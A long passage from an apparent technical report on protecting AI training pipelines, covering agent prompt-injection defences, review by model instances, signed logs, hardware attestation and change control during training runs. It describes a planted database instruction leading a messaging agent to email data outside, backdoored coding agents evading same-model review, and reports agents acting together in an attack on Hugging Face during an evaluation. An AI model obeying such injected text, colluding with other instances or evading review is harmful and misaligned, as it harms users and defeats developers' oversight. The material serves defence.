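CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted data. The plan is a short program. An interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs but cannot add a branch.

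CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but it also makes agents complete fewer tasks, and estimates of the reduction vary with the model. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that with the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 30% of the harmless tasks and no attack succeeded, while an undefended agent completed 64%. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a different benchmark, where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialists. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

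CaMeL is poorly suited to debugging because an engineer often can't tell which file to change until she has read the error message. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) traces this limitation to Biba's ban on reading down. Keeping untrusted content away from the privileged model is enough for tasks that can be planned without that content. But an agent that operates a computer sees trusted and untrusted content on the same screen, and treating the whole screen as untrusted would make the agent useless.

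Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, involves a person when the labels would block the agent (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). It gives the planner the policies, so that the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from U to T. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Biba's axioms include no such step for raising a label.

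Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier studies overstated how much label checks reduce task completion. Those studies compared protected agents that could not ask for approval with unprotected agents that acted as if they had unlimited approval. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES 50.1%, while an agent that had to ask before every consequential action could complete only 24.3%. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed only 19 human interventions over the whole benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES.

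Reducing the number of approval requests matters because people who see too many start approving them without reading. Even with fewer requests, an engineer who endorses a long documentation page to get a job finished may miss a sentence that an attacker added. The experiments assumed that a human would spot and stop any harmful action, so they did not measure such mistakes.

*Kairos* (2026) reports a much smaller drop in task completion without an attack, from 53.3% to 51.7% on a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Its defence cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. Under attack, however, the protected agent completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent. None of these benchmarks consists of changes to training code, so the effect on a frontier developer's work could be quite different.

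### Labels that disappear between agents

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents assign work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to summarize a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL kept that text away from the planning models of the database agent and the coordinator. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email as well as the Slack message.

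Biba's theorem rules out such a rise in trust over a chain of any length, as long as labels stay with the information. Here the label disappeared at the handover. The same could happen if one agent summarized bug reports and another edited training code based on the summary.

Multi-CaMeL, the defence proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the record of origin attached to the data. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and none with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two results is about nine attacks out of 4,745. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the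 two strongest models.

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume that the planning model is trustworthy. They can stop a web page from hijacking an uncompromised agent, but an agent with a backdoor can make a harmful edit without outside instruction, and that edit would be labeled T. In a scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, nine months pass before anyone notices a poisoned coding agent, and by then every system updated with its code is suspect. If the agent had been editing its developer's data filters, the damage could extend to the next model. Detecting such edits depends on whoever reviews the code.

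### Whether a second agent is a second party

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of harmful changes, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same change is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful changes get past both. That rises to 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 10% if it is 1. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Two instances of one model have the same weights, so their misses are likely to be strongly correlated.

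Review is less reliable when the reviewer is an instance of the same model that wrote the code. A careful agent corrects the mistakes it recognizes before submitting its work. The remaining mistakes are mostly ones the model doesn't recognize, and a reviewer with the same weights probably won't recognize them either. Testing the reviewer on faulty code written by people would therefore overestimate how well it checks its own model's work. Both instances would also share any planted behaviour, and signs in the codebase that trigger it in the author could trigger it in the reviewer, which reads the same codebase.

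*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adapts separation of duty to the notes that agents keep between sessions. It lets a note gain authority only when at least two parties vouch for it, and these must be "independent by construction", meaning that they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. For code review, Clark and Wilson's rule should also count two instances of one model as one party, because two agents could run in different departments under different administrators and still have identical weights. Separate instances can also act together, as several hundred OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

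A model other than the one that wrote the code is a better reviewer, but how much better depends on how the two models were trained. Two models from one developer may come from the same pre-trained checkpoint, which a lineage record would show. Models from different developers have different weights, but they may have learned from the same poisoned public code, and both may follow the same instruction hidden in a file. Using a competitor's model also exposes unreleased training code to that competitor.

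Human reviewers don't share the weights of the agent that wrote the code, and they can be held accountable for their decisions. They can also ask the engineer why she wanted the change. But their attention can lapse, particularly when an agent presents a long, tidy change that passes every test. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that developers using AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security.

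Automatic checks don't require trust in whoever wrote the code. If an agent claims that its change makes training faster without altering the result, a program can run the old and new versions on the same batches from the same checkpoint and compare the weights, allowing for rounding. Another program can reject any change to the mixture file beyond the one source named in the request. The agent must not be able to edit these checks, so they need a higher integrity level than the code they examine. The checks are also narrow. The comparison would miss code that behaves differently only on batches outside the test, and it doesn't work for changes that are supposed to alter the result. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for coding agents rely instead on a model's judgment.

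The case for AI reviewers is that people can't keep up with the number of changes agents submit. If agents submit 1,000 changes a day and staff have time to read 200 of them properly, staff who catch 90% of the harmful changes they read will catch 18% of the total, assuming the harmful changes are spread evenly. An AI reviewer that reads everything and catches 60% of the harmful changes catches more than three times as many. It applies the same checklist to the last change of the day as to the first. A developer can also test it on thousands of planted faults, far more than staff would have time to read.

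This argument is strong for ordinary bugs but weaker against an attacker, who doesn't spread harmful changes evenly and can look for a kind that the model always passes. A group of human reviewers who miss such a change once may catch it the next time, but every copy of the model is likely to miss it again. A developer can get most of the benefit of AI reviewers by letting them reject a change or refer it to a person, without counting them as the second approver. A mistaken approval is worse than a mistaken rejection, which only wastes some time, because it could put a harmful change into a production run.

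## Signed records, append-only logs and isolated hardware

An approval offers little protection if someone can swap the approved file before the training run starts. Clark and Wilson's enforcement rules require the system to prevent this. Rule E1, for instance, lets only certified procedures change constrained data. But a training pipeline passes files between build servers, storage systems and thousands of chips, and no single operating system controls them all, so each system needs a way to check what the others did.

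### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash identifies the exact bytes of a file, and a digital signature also identifies who vouched for them. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing one byte of the file makes the signature invalid.

A single hash is awkward for a large dataset, because a machine that needs ten documents would have to read all of them to check it. A Merkle tree solves this. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four documents with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

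r = h(h(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ h(h₃ ‖ h₄)),

where ‖ joins two strings. To check the first document against r, a machine needs only that document, h₂ and h(h₃ ‖ h₄). In a dataset of 10 billion documents, it needs 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies this to audio data. Each entry also covers the example's label, and the training program checks the root before it loads anything and stops if the root does not match.

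An append-only log accepts new entries, but nobody can change or delete old ones without being detected. Many of these logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, whose root is a hash that depends on every entry. Anyone who saved an earlier root can check whether the current log still contains every entry it had then.

| Tool | Rule it serves | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | C1, in part | Confirms that a file is the registered one |
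| Signature | E3 | Authenticates the person or program behind a record |
| Append-only log | C4 | Preserves the record of each procedure |
| Signed permission list | E4 | Shows that the certifier made the latest change |
| Gate that checks files before loading | E1 and E2 | Refuses files from uncertified programs or unauthorized users |
| Trusted execution environment | E1 | Stops administrators from altering data while a certified program uses it |

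Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a CPU needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and fills 8.6 GB. Their system hashes models on the GPU up to 269 times faster, so a developer could check a model every time a job loads it.

Sentry also works with shuffled training data. It adds up the hashes of individual examples, so their order doesn't matter, and it keeps a separate total for each source. A developer could use these totals to discover that a job had made twenty passes over an obscure source when the mixture file declared one. However, a total is complete only after the job has read the data, so this check can detect the extra passes but not prevent them.

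### One checkpoint through an attested pipeline

Ordinary software already has standards for much of this, and *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) summarizes the main ones. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines graded protections for build systems, which turn source code into runnable programs, and a format for recording how they made each program. With in-toto, a pipeline's owner specifies who must perform each step and in what order, and a verifier compares signed records with that plan. This is close to rule E2, which ties users to particular procedures and data. Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) signs finished models, which proves that a file is authentic but doesn't show how the developer made it.

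A developer could combine these tools to follow one checkpoint:

1. The build system takes source code that a reviewer has signed, builds the training program and signs a record containing the hashes of both.
2. The data store calculates a Merkle root over the filtered documents. It signs a manifest that lists the root, the sources and the filter's version.
3. The training job checks those signatures and the reviewer's signature on the configuration. It recalculates the hashes of its program, configuration and starting weights, and checks each document against the root as it loads.
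4. When the job saves a checkpoint, it signs a record of the checkpoint's hash together with the hashes of all the input records.
5. Before a fine-tuning job or the release service loads the checkpoint, a gate recalculates its hash and follows the records back to their declared starting points. If a record is missing, or carries the signature of someone without permission for that step, the gate refuses to load the file.

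Each record contains the hashes of earlier ones, so altering an early record invalidates every record that depends on it. The chain also supplies the lineage required for Biba's corruption level. When an engineer resumes a crashed run, the hash of the starting weights must match a checkpoint from the same run. Otherwise she could resume from a model trained elsewhere.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a gate with three possible outcomes: allow, quarantine or block. The gate checks claims about data, code, settings and output. It also checks claims about the software libraries, random seeds and chip drivers that a verifier would need to repeat the run. In one example, a team downloads an outside model that has no signer's identity and is in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the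 file then tries to contact the internet during a test in a confined environment, the gate blocks the model.

Quarantine suits a company that uses other people's models, many of which have no signed history. A frontier developer controls every step after the crawl, so it can refuse any of its own production checkpoints whose signed history is incomplete. Tan and colleagues present a design and a test plan but no results, so the number of harmless files such a gate would delay is unknown.

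### Atlas, AIBoMGen and TAIBOM

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, follows most of the steps above. A program running alongside the training job hashes every input and output, records what the job does, and signs the record with a key generated inside protected hardware. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, and every record goes into an append-only log. A verifier checks the signatures and file hashes, the hardware's evidence about the program, and the chain of earlier steps as far back as its policy requires.

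Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in every test. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, though storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary, and the models were far smaller than frontier models.

Atlas assumes that outside computing providers, model-sharing sites and model makers may cheat, but that the log and the verifiers can be trusted. This suits a customer who rents computers from a provider it doesn't trust, but it suits a frontier developer less well, because the insider it fears may administer the log. For convenience, the prototype puts the verifier in the same component that writes the records. A production version should separate them, for the same reason that Clark-Wilson bars a person who certifies a procedure from executing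 it.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes the training platform itself the trusted party instead of relying on protected hardware. Users upload data, a model and settings, but they have no command line and cannot run their own code. A fixed program trains the model, hashes everything and signs the result. Vandendriessche and colleagues report negligible overhead.

Of these systems, this platform applies rule E1 most strictly, since only approved procedures can touch the data. It is also the most restrictive, because it supports only a few kinds of classification and regression, and anyone who wants a new training method must first get it approved and built in. Frontier researchers change their training code constantly, so a developer could impose these restrictions on production runs but hardly on experiments. The platform's administrators can still forge its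 records.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what the records should contain. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, with signed, linked entries for each dataset, the training code, the configuration and the resulting weights. If someone discovers a security hole in a software library, the developer can follow the links to every model trained using that library.

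TAIBOM relies on honest data providers, honest signing authorities and secure signing systems. Safronov and colleagues state that "trusted" in their sense does not mean "secure". They report no overhead measurements, but they worry about signing petabytes of data and suggest signing only a sample of the blocks. Sampling would be a mistake for training data, because an insider who can see which blocks are signed could put all the poisoned data in the unsigned ones. The overhead doesn't require sampling either, since a thousand ordinary processors could hash a petabyte in about 50 minutes at the slowest speed that Gan and Ghodsi measured.

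### What isolated hardware attests

The training job's signature is only as reliable as the machine that runs the job, because an administrator could pause the program, change the weights in memory and let the program sign the altered result. Trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor, can prevent this tampering. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier compares the hash with that of the approved program before accepting anything the environment signs.

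During training, an isolated hardware environment can attest that an approved program ran on genuine hardware, read files with certain hashes and wrote a checkpoint with a certain hash. It cannot attest that the files were fit to train on. If someone altered the filter's output before the job read it, the attestation will contain the hash of the altered data. A signed manifest detects only changes made after the data store signed it.

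One remedy is to sign data where it originates. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* describes sensors that sign their own readings, but notes that the signatures do not cover labels from human annotators. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) explains that the secure connections websites use do not sign the data they carry. A crawler collecting web text can therefore verify which site it is connected to, but cannot later prove to anyone else what the site sent.

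Websites could start signing their pages, or a separate program could certify the download using protected hardware or a cryptographic proof, without any change to the website. Juels and Koushanfar have in mind private records, such as a patient's hospital file, where the source is reputable but the person who passes the file on may not be. On the open web, their method would reveal whether an employee had edited pages after the crawl. It would not detect a poisoned page on an attacker's own site, because that page would come with a genuine proof of origin. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

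Isolated hardware also doesn't fully protect training while it runs. The host's operating system still decides when each part of the program runs, and *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* cites an attack that lowered a model's accuracy by manipulating this timing alone. Checking the hashes of the program and the data would not have detected the attack. The survey also lists security holes in Intel's TDX, the technology that Atlas uses, including some in its attestation service.

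AI chips have lagged behind ordinary processors in support for protected execution. According to the survey, research designs that extended protection to GPUs slowed them by up to 41%, while a design for a Graphcore AI chip slowed it by less than 5%. NVIDIA then built protected execution into its H100 chips. But the survey found no solution that scaled to several accelerators, and Spoczynski and colleagues left GPU attestation and training across many machines to future work.

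A frontier run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which exchange updates at every step. An insider could alter the weights through a single unattested chip or unprotected link. The published evidence is therefore much stronger for attested fine-tuning on a few machines than for attested pre-training. That evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer accelerators may have narrowed the gap. A developer choosing hardware should check whether attestation covers the links between chips as well as each chip.

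### How much of a run to store

Comparing a model with a reference hash works well after training. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that there is no stable hash to compare with during training, because the weights change at every step. They suggest storing a snapshot of the run's state at each step but expect storage to be a bottleneck.

A common training setup uses about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight used in most calculations, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For a model with one trillion parameters, one snapshot takes

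10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes,

and a run of 100,000 steps would need 1.4 million terabytes, or 1.4 exabytes. A 32-byte hash for each step would need only 3.2 megabytes in total. The hashes can confirm that a surviving snapshot is the one the job recorded. They cannot restore a lost state or explain how the weights reached it.

The usual compromise is to store snapshots at intervals and recreate the states between them by repeating the recorded steps. The table assumes a 60-day run, or about 52 seconds per step, with engineers repeating the steps on the same cluster at the same speed.

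| Snapshot every | Number of snapshots | Storage | Longest wait to recreate a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100,000 | 1.4 exabytes | None |
| 100 steps | 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 steps | 100 | 1.4 petabytes | 14 hours |
| 10,000 steps | 10 | 140 terabytes | 6 days |

The wait matters because taking a frontier cluster away from other work is expensive. A developer can reduce both the wait and the storage needed by keeping recent snapshots close together and thinning out older ones. Keeping one every 100 steps for the latest 5,000 steps takes 700 terabytes. Keeping one every 5,000 steps for the whole run adds at most 280 terabytes, for a total of just under a petabyte.

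Before the closely spaced snapshots are deleted, a verifier should repeat a few randomly chosen segments of training. The job must enter its hashes in the log before the verifier chooses, or an insider could learn which segments will be checked and tamper only with the others. If investigators suspect an older segment after the deletion, they may have to repeat up to three days of training.

Hashes alone are also a poor way to check a repeated segment, because rounding differences change them completely even when the rerun is honest. The verifier therefore needs stored snapshots from the start and end of the segment, unless training becomes fully repeatable, which Banerjee and Aarne consider a promising research direction.

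To produce the 3.2 megabytes of hashes, the job must read 14 terabytes at every step. If 1,000 machines share the task, each has 14 gigabytes to hash. At Gan and Ghodsi's slowest processor speed, hashing that much takes 42 seconds, nearly as long as the training step. At their best GPU speed it takes about 0.2 seconds, so hashing every step is practical only on the GPUs.

### How attestation fails

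All these tools can work correctly and still let a harmful change through. If a careless reviewer signs the data engineer's change to the mixture file, every signature is valid, the chain is complete, and the gate lets the run start. Safronov and colleagues list detecting data poisoning among TAIBOM's uses, but comparing hashes reveals only changes made after somebody signed the data.

Someone who steals a signing key can produce a valid record for a model trained elsewhere. If the gate accepts only records that also appear in the log, the thief must add an entry there, and the key's owner can notice a signature she did not make. The log helps only if someone compares its entries with what each key holder did.

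Once the developer discovers the theft, it must revoke the key and decide which earlier signatures to trust. Signatures made before the theft are still good if their dates come from the log rather than the signer, but the developer may know only when it noticed the theft, not when it happened. Safronov and colleagues leave the withdrawal of signatures to future work. Withdrawal is harder for models than for ordinary software. A company can replace a bad library and rebuild a program in an hour. Withdrawing a dataset's signature casts doubt on every checkpoint trained on it, and retraining may take months, so managers will be under pressure to make an exception.

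A compromised build system can add malicious code to the training program and sign a record that lists the reviewed source as the program's origin. Reviewers won't see the added code because they read the source, not the built program. Protected hardware does not help either, because the verifier's approved hash comes from the same build system. A better defence is to build the source on two systems run by different administrators and have the gate accept the program only if the hashes match. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes.

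An administrator who controls both the log and the gate can defeat every protection described so far by writing a false history, calculating a new root for it and setting the gate to accept the result. The Merkle tree reveals the forgery only to someone who holds an older root. The developer should therefore send each new root to people the administrator does not control, such as an outside auditor, or publish it, as *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests. Hourly roots total about 280 kilobytes a year and reveal nothing about the training data. The recipients also need to compare roots with one another, because the administrator could show the gate one log and the auditor another.

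Outside copies of the root make a false history detectable, but the administrator can still switch off the gate and load any checkpoint. To prevent that, the developer has to put different teams in charge of the log and the gate and split the key that authorizes cluster jobs between the two teams. Neither team could then start a job from an unrecorded checkpoint without the other's help.

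## Applying the rules without stopping research

A gate that rejects unapproved files causes little trouble in an accounts department, where a payroll program may stay the same for years. It causes more trouble in AI research, where researchers change their programs daily, discard many of their experiments and alter large training runs in progress. Clark and Wilson warned that certification is complex and prone to error, and that staff must repeat it after every change to a program.

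*No Second Run* (2026), an account of how SII and Xinxu AI trained a 30-billion-parameter model called 801-30B, reports more than 130 versions of the project's infrastructure code in three months. To certify every version, certifiers would have had to finish about two per working day, assuming about 65 working days. They would also have had to certify six data pipelines, with more than 30 processing stages, and recertify them whenever engineers fixed a fault.

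### What engineers change during a run

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team estimated more than 70 automatic ones. The run therefore restarted roughly once every 14 hours.

The team also changed the run on purpose when the training error shot up. They lowered the step size and resumed from earlier checkpoints. They reduced the cap on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3, tried a simpler optimizer and switched back, and moved to a newer version of Megatron, the library that spread the model across the chips.

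Later open projects changed their runs just as freely. Marin, a Stanford-led project that trains models in public, says the five phases of its 8-billion-parameter run were "not planned in advance". It made even larger changes to its 32-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarizes the repairs to that model's storage and data loading.

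| Run | Restarts and abandoned training | Code | Settings | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic | Newer Megatron version; optimizer swapped and restored | Step size, update cap, number scaling | No change reported |
| Marin 8B (2025) | Side experiments left out of the final model | Position encoding corrected | Batch size, step-size schedule, a new penalty term | New mixture in three of the five phases |
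| Marin 32B (2025) | Returned to step 80,000 after failed repairs and to step 160,000 after a faulty final phase | Model design, shuffling method, filters for bad updates | Batch size twice, update cap | New mixture for the final phase, then extra Python code |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Started again after 1 trillion tokens | Initialization bug fixed; data loader replaced | Planned decay of the step size | Planned new mixtures in two later stages |
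| 801-30B (2026) | Two pilot runs stopped, at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens | More than 130 versions over the project | Step size, optimizer assignments, load balancing | Faulty web, code and synthetic data cleaned up |

The most drastic change in the table is the new design for Marin 32B. After 80,000 steps, sudden jumps in the training error became unavoidable. The team first rebuilt the optimizer's state, then tried a different optimizer, but neither worked. They then added a normalization step to the model and loaded the old weights into the new version. The error recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the jumps stopped. Some changes had nothing to do with the model. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) explains that the project moved to older chips when newer ones became scarce, which required a small change to how the program used memory.

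AI agents have begun to make such changes themselves. In *AutoRL* (2026), agents managed reinforcement-learning runs and could make "hot" changes without stopping training. Of six selected examples, four repaired the grader and two adjusted a penalty that limits how far the model drifts from a reference version. Hot changes complicate attestation because a hash taken when the program started does not cover a grader loaded later. The job should save a checkpoint before each hot change, and the log should record the step at which the new grader took effect. *AutoRL* kept the evaluation grader fixed, so a change to the training grader could not improve the evaluation score merely by altering the test.

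These counts overstate the need for certification. Hardware failures caused most of OPT's restarts, and restarting from the same files after a chip fails changes nothing that a reviewer has approved. Engineers can send data changes planned before launch, like those for SmolLM3, to a reviewer weeks ahead. The hard cases are unplanned changes to a run that already has problems. Frontier developers do not publish comparable logs, so outsiders cannot tell how many such changes a frontier run has.

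### What it costs to wait for a reviewer

Suppose a production run uses 16,000 accelerators (AI chips) at $2 an hour each. If the whole cluster stands idle during a two-hour review, the review costs

16,000 × 2 hours × $2 = $64,000.

The price is a reasonable assumption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used $1.75 per GPU-hour for its cost estimate, which would make the figure $56,000.

An engineer can often avoid this cost by changing when the review happens. A change planned before launch needs only a reviewer's time and a short test on a few chips. In an emergency, the engineer can make the change at once and have it reviewed afterwards. If the reviewer rejects it, the run returns to the checkpoint saved before the change and loses all training done since. If p is the probability of rejection and T is the number of hours until the decision, the expected loss is p × T × $32,000.

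| How the developer handles the change | Chip-hours lost, on average | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the cluster for a two-hour review | 32,000 | $64,000 |
| Review before launch, with a two-hour test on 64 chips | 128 | $256 |
| Change now, decide two hours later, reject 5% | 1,600 | $3,200 |
| Change at night, decide 12 hours later, reject 5% | 9,600 | $19,200 |

Even with the 12-hour delay, later review is cheaper than a two-hour hold unless reviewers reject more than one change in six. But a reviewer who arrives in the morning knows that rejecting the change will throw away $384,000 of computing. This will tempt her to approve it, though short deadlines reduce the temptation.

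Later review is safe only if the change cannot spread before the decision. A developer could use the following procedure:

1. The job saves a checkpoint, and the log records the exact change, the engineer's name and her reason.
2. The run continues, but every later checkpoint carries an "unreviewed" mark.
3. The gate refuses to release a marked checkpoint, use it in another production run or let it generate training data.
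4. A reviewer approves the change, which clears the mark, or rejects it, which sends the run back to the saved checkpoint.

This relaxes the two-person rule for a run in progress but not for release. It works much better for changes to settings than for changes to code. Before anyone reviews it, new code could tamper with the log or the saved checkpoint, so emergency code should run only where it cannot write to either.

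The total cost also depends on how often engineers need a review. A 60-day run on this cluster costs about $46 million. If each of 35 restarts led to a two-hour hold, the holds would cost $2.2 million, or nearly 5% of the run. If only five restarts involved new settings or code and the rest reused approved files, the cost would fall to $320,000, or 0.7%.

### Lipner's split between development and production

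The usual compromise is to let researchers experiment freely and apply strict rules only to promotion into production runs. Most activity can then stay outside those rules. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 used over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run.

Steven Lipner proposed a similar division for commercial computing in 1982. *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, lists his five requirements. The right-hand column applies them to training.

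| Lipner's requirement | Equivalent in a training pipeline |
|---|---|
| Users run existing production programs and do not write their own | Production jobs run only promoted code |
| Programmers develop on a separate system and get real data there through a special process | Researchers experiment on copies of datasets and checkpoints |
| Installing a program in production requires a special process | Code, data and settings enter production runs only by promotion |
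| Someone controls and audits that process | A gate checks approvals, and a log records each promotion |
| Managers and auditors can see the system's state and its logs | Reviewers can inspect the run as well as the request |

Lipner enforced these requirements by combining secrecy labels from Bell-LaPadula with integrity labels from Biba. Developers' labels let them write to development files but not to production files. Only system controllers can relabel a development program as production code, so only they can install it. In Clark and Wilson's terms, a new program is unconstrained data until someone certifies it as a transformation procedure.

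Lipner's first version used only secrecy labels and was too rigid. If a production database was damaged, no developer could run a program to repair it. The fuller version added a repair role with the integrity label (ISL, {IP}), where ISL is the lowest integrity class and IP marks production. Production data has the same label, but production code has the label (IO, {IP}), and IO ranks above ISL. Under Biba's ban on writing up, repair staff can therefore correct the data but cannot change the code.

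Copying this role directly would be a mistake for AI developers, because nobody can check hand-edited weights the way an auditor checks a corrected bank balance. Instead, an on-call engineer should be able to choose from a list of certified repairs, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint or skipping a damaged batch.

The list can also include changes to a setting within a range that a reviewer approved before launch. If the approved range for the cap on updates were 0.1 to 1.0, OPT's change from 1.0 to 0.3 and Marin 32B's change from 1.0 to 0.2 would have needed no new review. The reviewer certifies one procedure with limits instead of a new procedure for each value. For the step size, the range should only allow reductions. An engineer who had planted documents in the training data might strengthen their effect if she could raise the step size while the run was training on them.

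### How experiments reach production anyway

Promotion rules depend on everyone knowing which runs are experiments. But a promising experiment may become a product because nobody wants to pay to repeat the run. Marin's 8B team began without a settled recipe and "just started training with what we had". At a company, a manager might decide months into such a run that its checkpoint was good enough to release.

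A checkpoint needs a stricter promotion rule than code because reviewers cannot read its weights as they would an experimental script. It should qualify for promotion only if records identify all the code, data and settings that went into it and reviewers approve those inputs. Developers can keep later promotion possible by automatically logging file hashes for every run above a certain size.

The cleaner alternative is to promote what researchers learned but not the experimental weights. SII and Xinxu AI did this with 801-30B, though not for security reasons. They stopped both pilots, revised the code, data and settings, and trained the main model from random weights. The pilots used 4 trillion tokens and the main run 11.8 trillion, so a developer doing this solely for security would use a lot of extra compute.

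A researcher's edit can also reach production without promotion if experiments and production runs import the same library, because a production run can pick up the edit at the next update. The production job should accept only a library version with an approved hash. That version will have to change at times, as when the OPT team changed its Megatron version partly to stabilize training.

Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) recommends a quick test for such updates. Argonne maintains its own copy of a public training library and runs a short, repeatable training job before accepting changes from the original. The error, gradient size and peak memory use must exactly match an earlier baseline. This will catch many accidents, but it has the same limits as comparing the old and new versions of an agent's code on the same batches.

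Shared storage causes the same trouble. Marin's first attempt at a final phase for its 32B model included test questions from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The team had already corrected the preprocessing script to remove the file, but the cluster still held a copy of the dataset made before the correction. The team investigated because the contaminated model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on the standard version of the test. The leaked questions used a different format, and training on them had apparently made the standard format harder for the model. Marin discarded the phase, which had used 1.07 trillion tokens, because of the contamination and a poor shuffling method. A gate that compared the dataset's recorded script version with the approved one would have rejected the old copy.

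Research results can also influence a production run without any file crossing the boundary. Marin ran short side experiments to decide what data to use in the last phases of its 8B run. Others showed that the model's output layer was growing out of control, so the team added a penalty in the final phase that fixed the problem. These were good reasons to change the run, but the information reached production through people, and neither Biba's labels nor a file's lineage would record it. An insider could falsify an experiment and let honest colleagues propose and approve the change she wanted.

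To prevent this, a second person can repeat the experiments that decide important changes, using promoted code and data. Reviewers can also approve the options before the experiment chooses among them. If they approve ten possible shares for a data source, a falsified result can convey at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to the production run. Letting an agent receive only a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted web page applies the same idea. This protection fails if one of the ten options is harmful, so the reviewer has to inspect the data behind every option.

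### What earlier systems gave up for usability

Designers of ordinary operating systems faced the same conflict and usually weakened the rules. In an early example from 1986, Pozzo and Gray gave each program on the LOCUS system a credibility rating. According to the University of Illinois slides, users could still run a program with a low rating, but only deliberately, through a special "run-untrusted" command.

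Four later systems relaxed Biba or Clark-Wilson in different ways:

| System | What it relaxed | What that cost in protection |
|---|---|---|
| LOMAC (2000), an add-on for Linux | Processes may read untrusted data and drop to a lower level, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy; selected trusted programs are exempt from the drop | An attacker who deceives an exempt program keeps its high level |
| Windows integrity levels (from Windows Vista, 2007) | Processes may read files of lower integrity without losing their own level | A malicious document can still corrupt the ordinary program that opens it |
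| CW-Lite (2006) | Only inputs that can receive untrusted data need a filter, and nobody has to prove the whole program correct | Security depends on a filter that the developer merely declares adequate |
| UMIP (2007), for Linux | Some programs may handle network data and keep their level; file labels come from existing permissions | It targets network attacks rather than insiders, and inherits mistakes in the permissions |

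Timothy Fraser designed LOMAC to run existing software with little or no configuration. He thought administrators would more readily adopt modest protection that fitted their habits than strong protection that broke their programs. UMIP's designers likewise wanted it to be no harder to set up than the operating system.

All four systems relaxed their rules for untrusted input but still limited what low-integrity processes could write. Developers that train on web text do much the same when they follow Biba's ring policy. LOMAC's exemptions show the drawback of relaxing the rules, because a production training job on web text would need an exemption even though it is the program that poisoned text is meant to influence.

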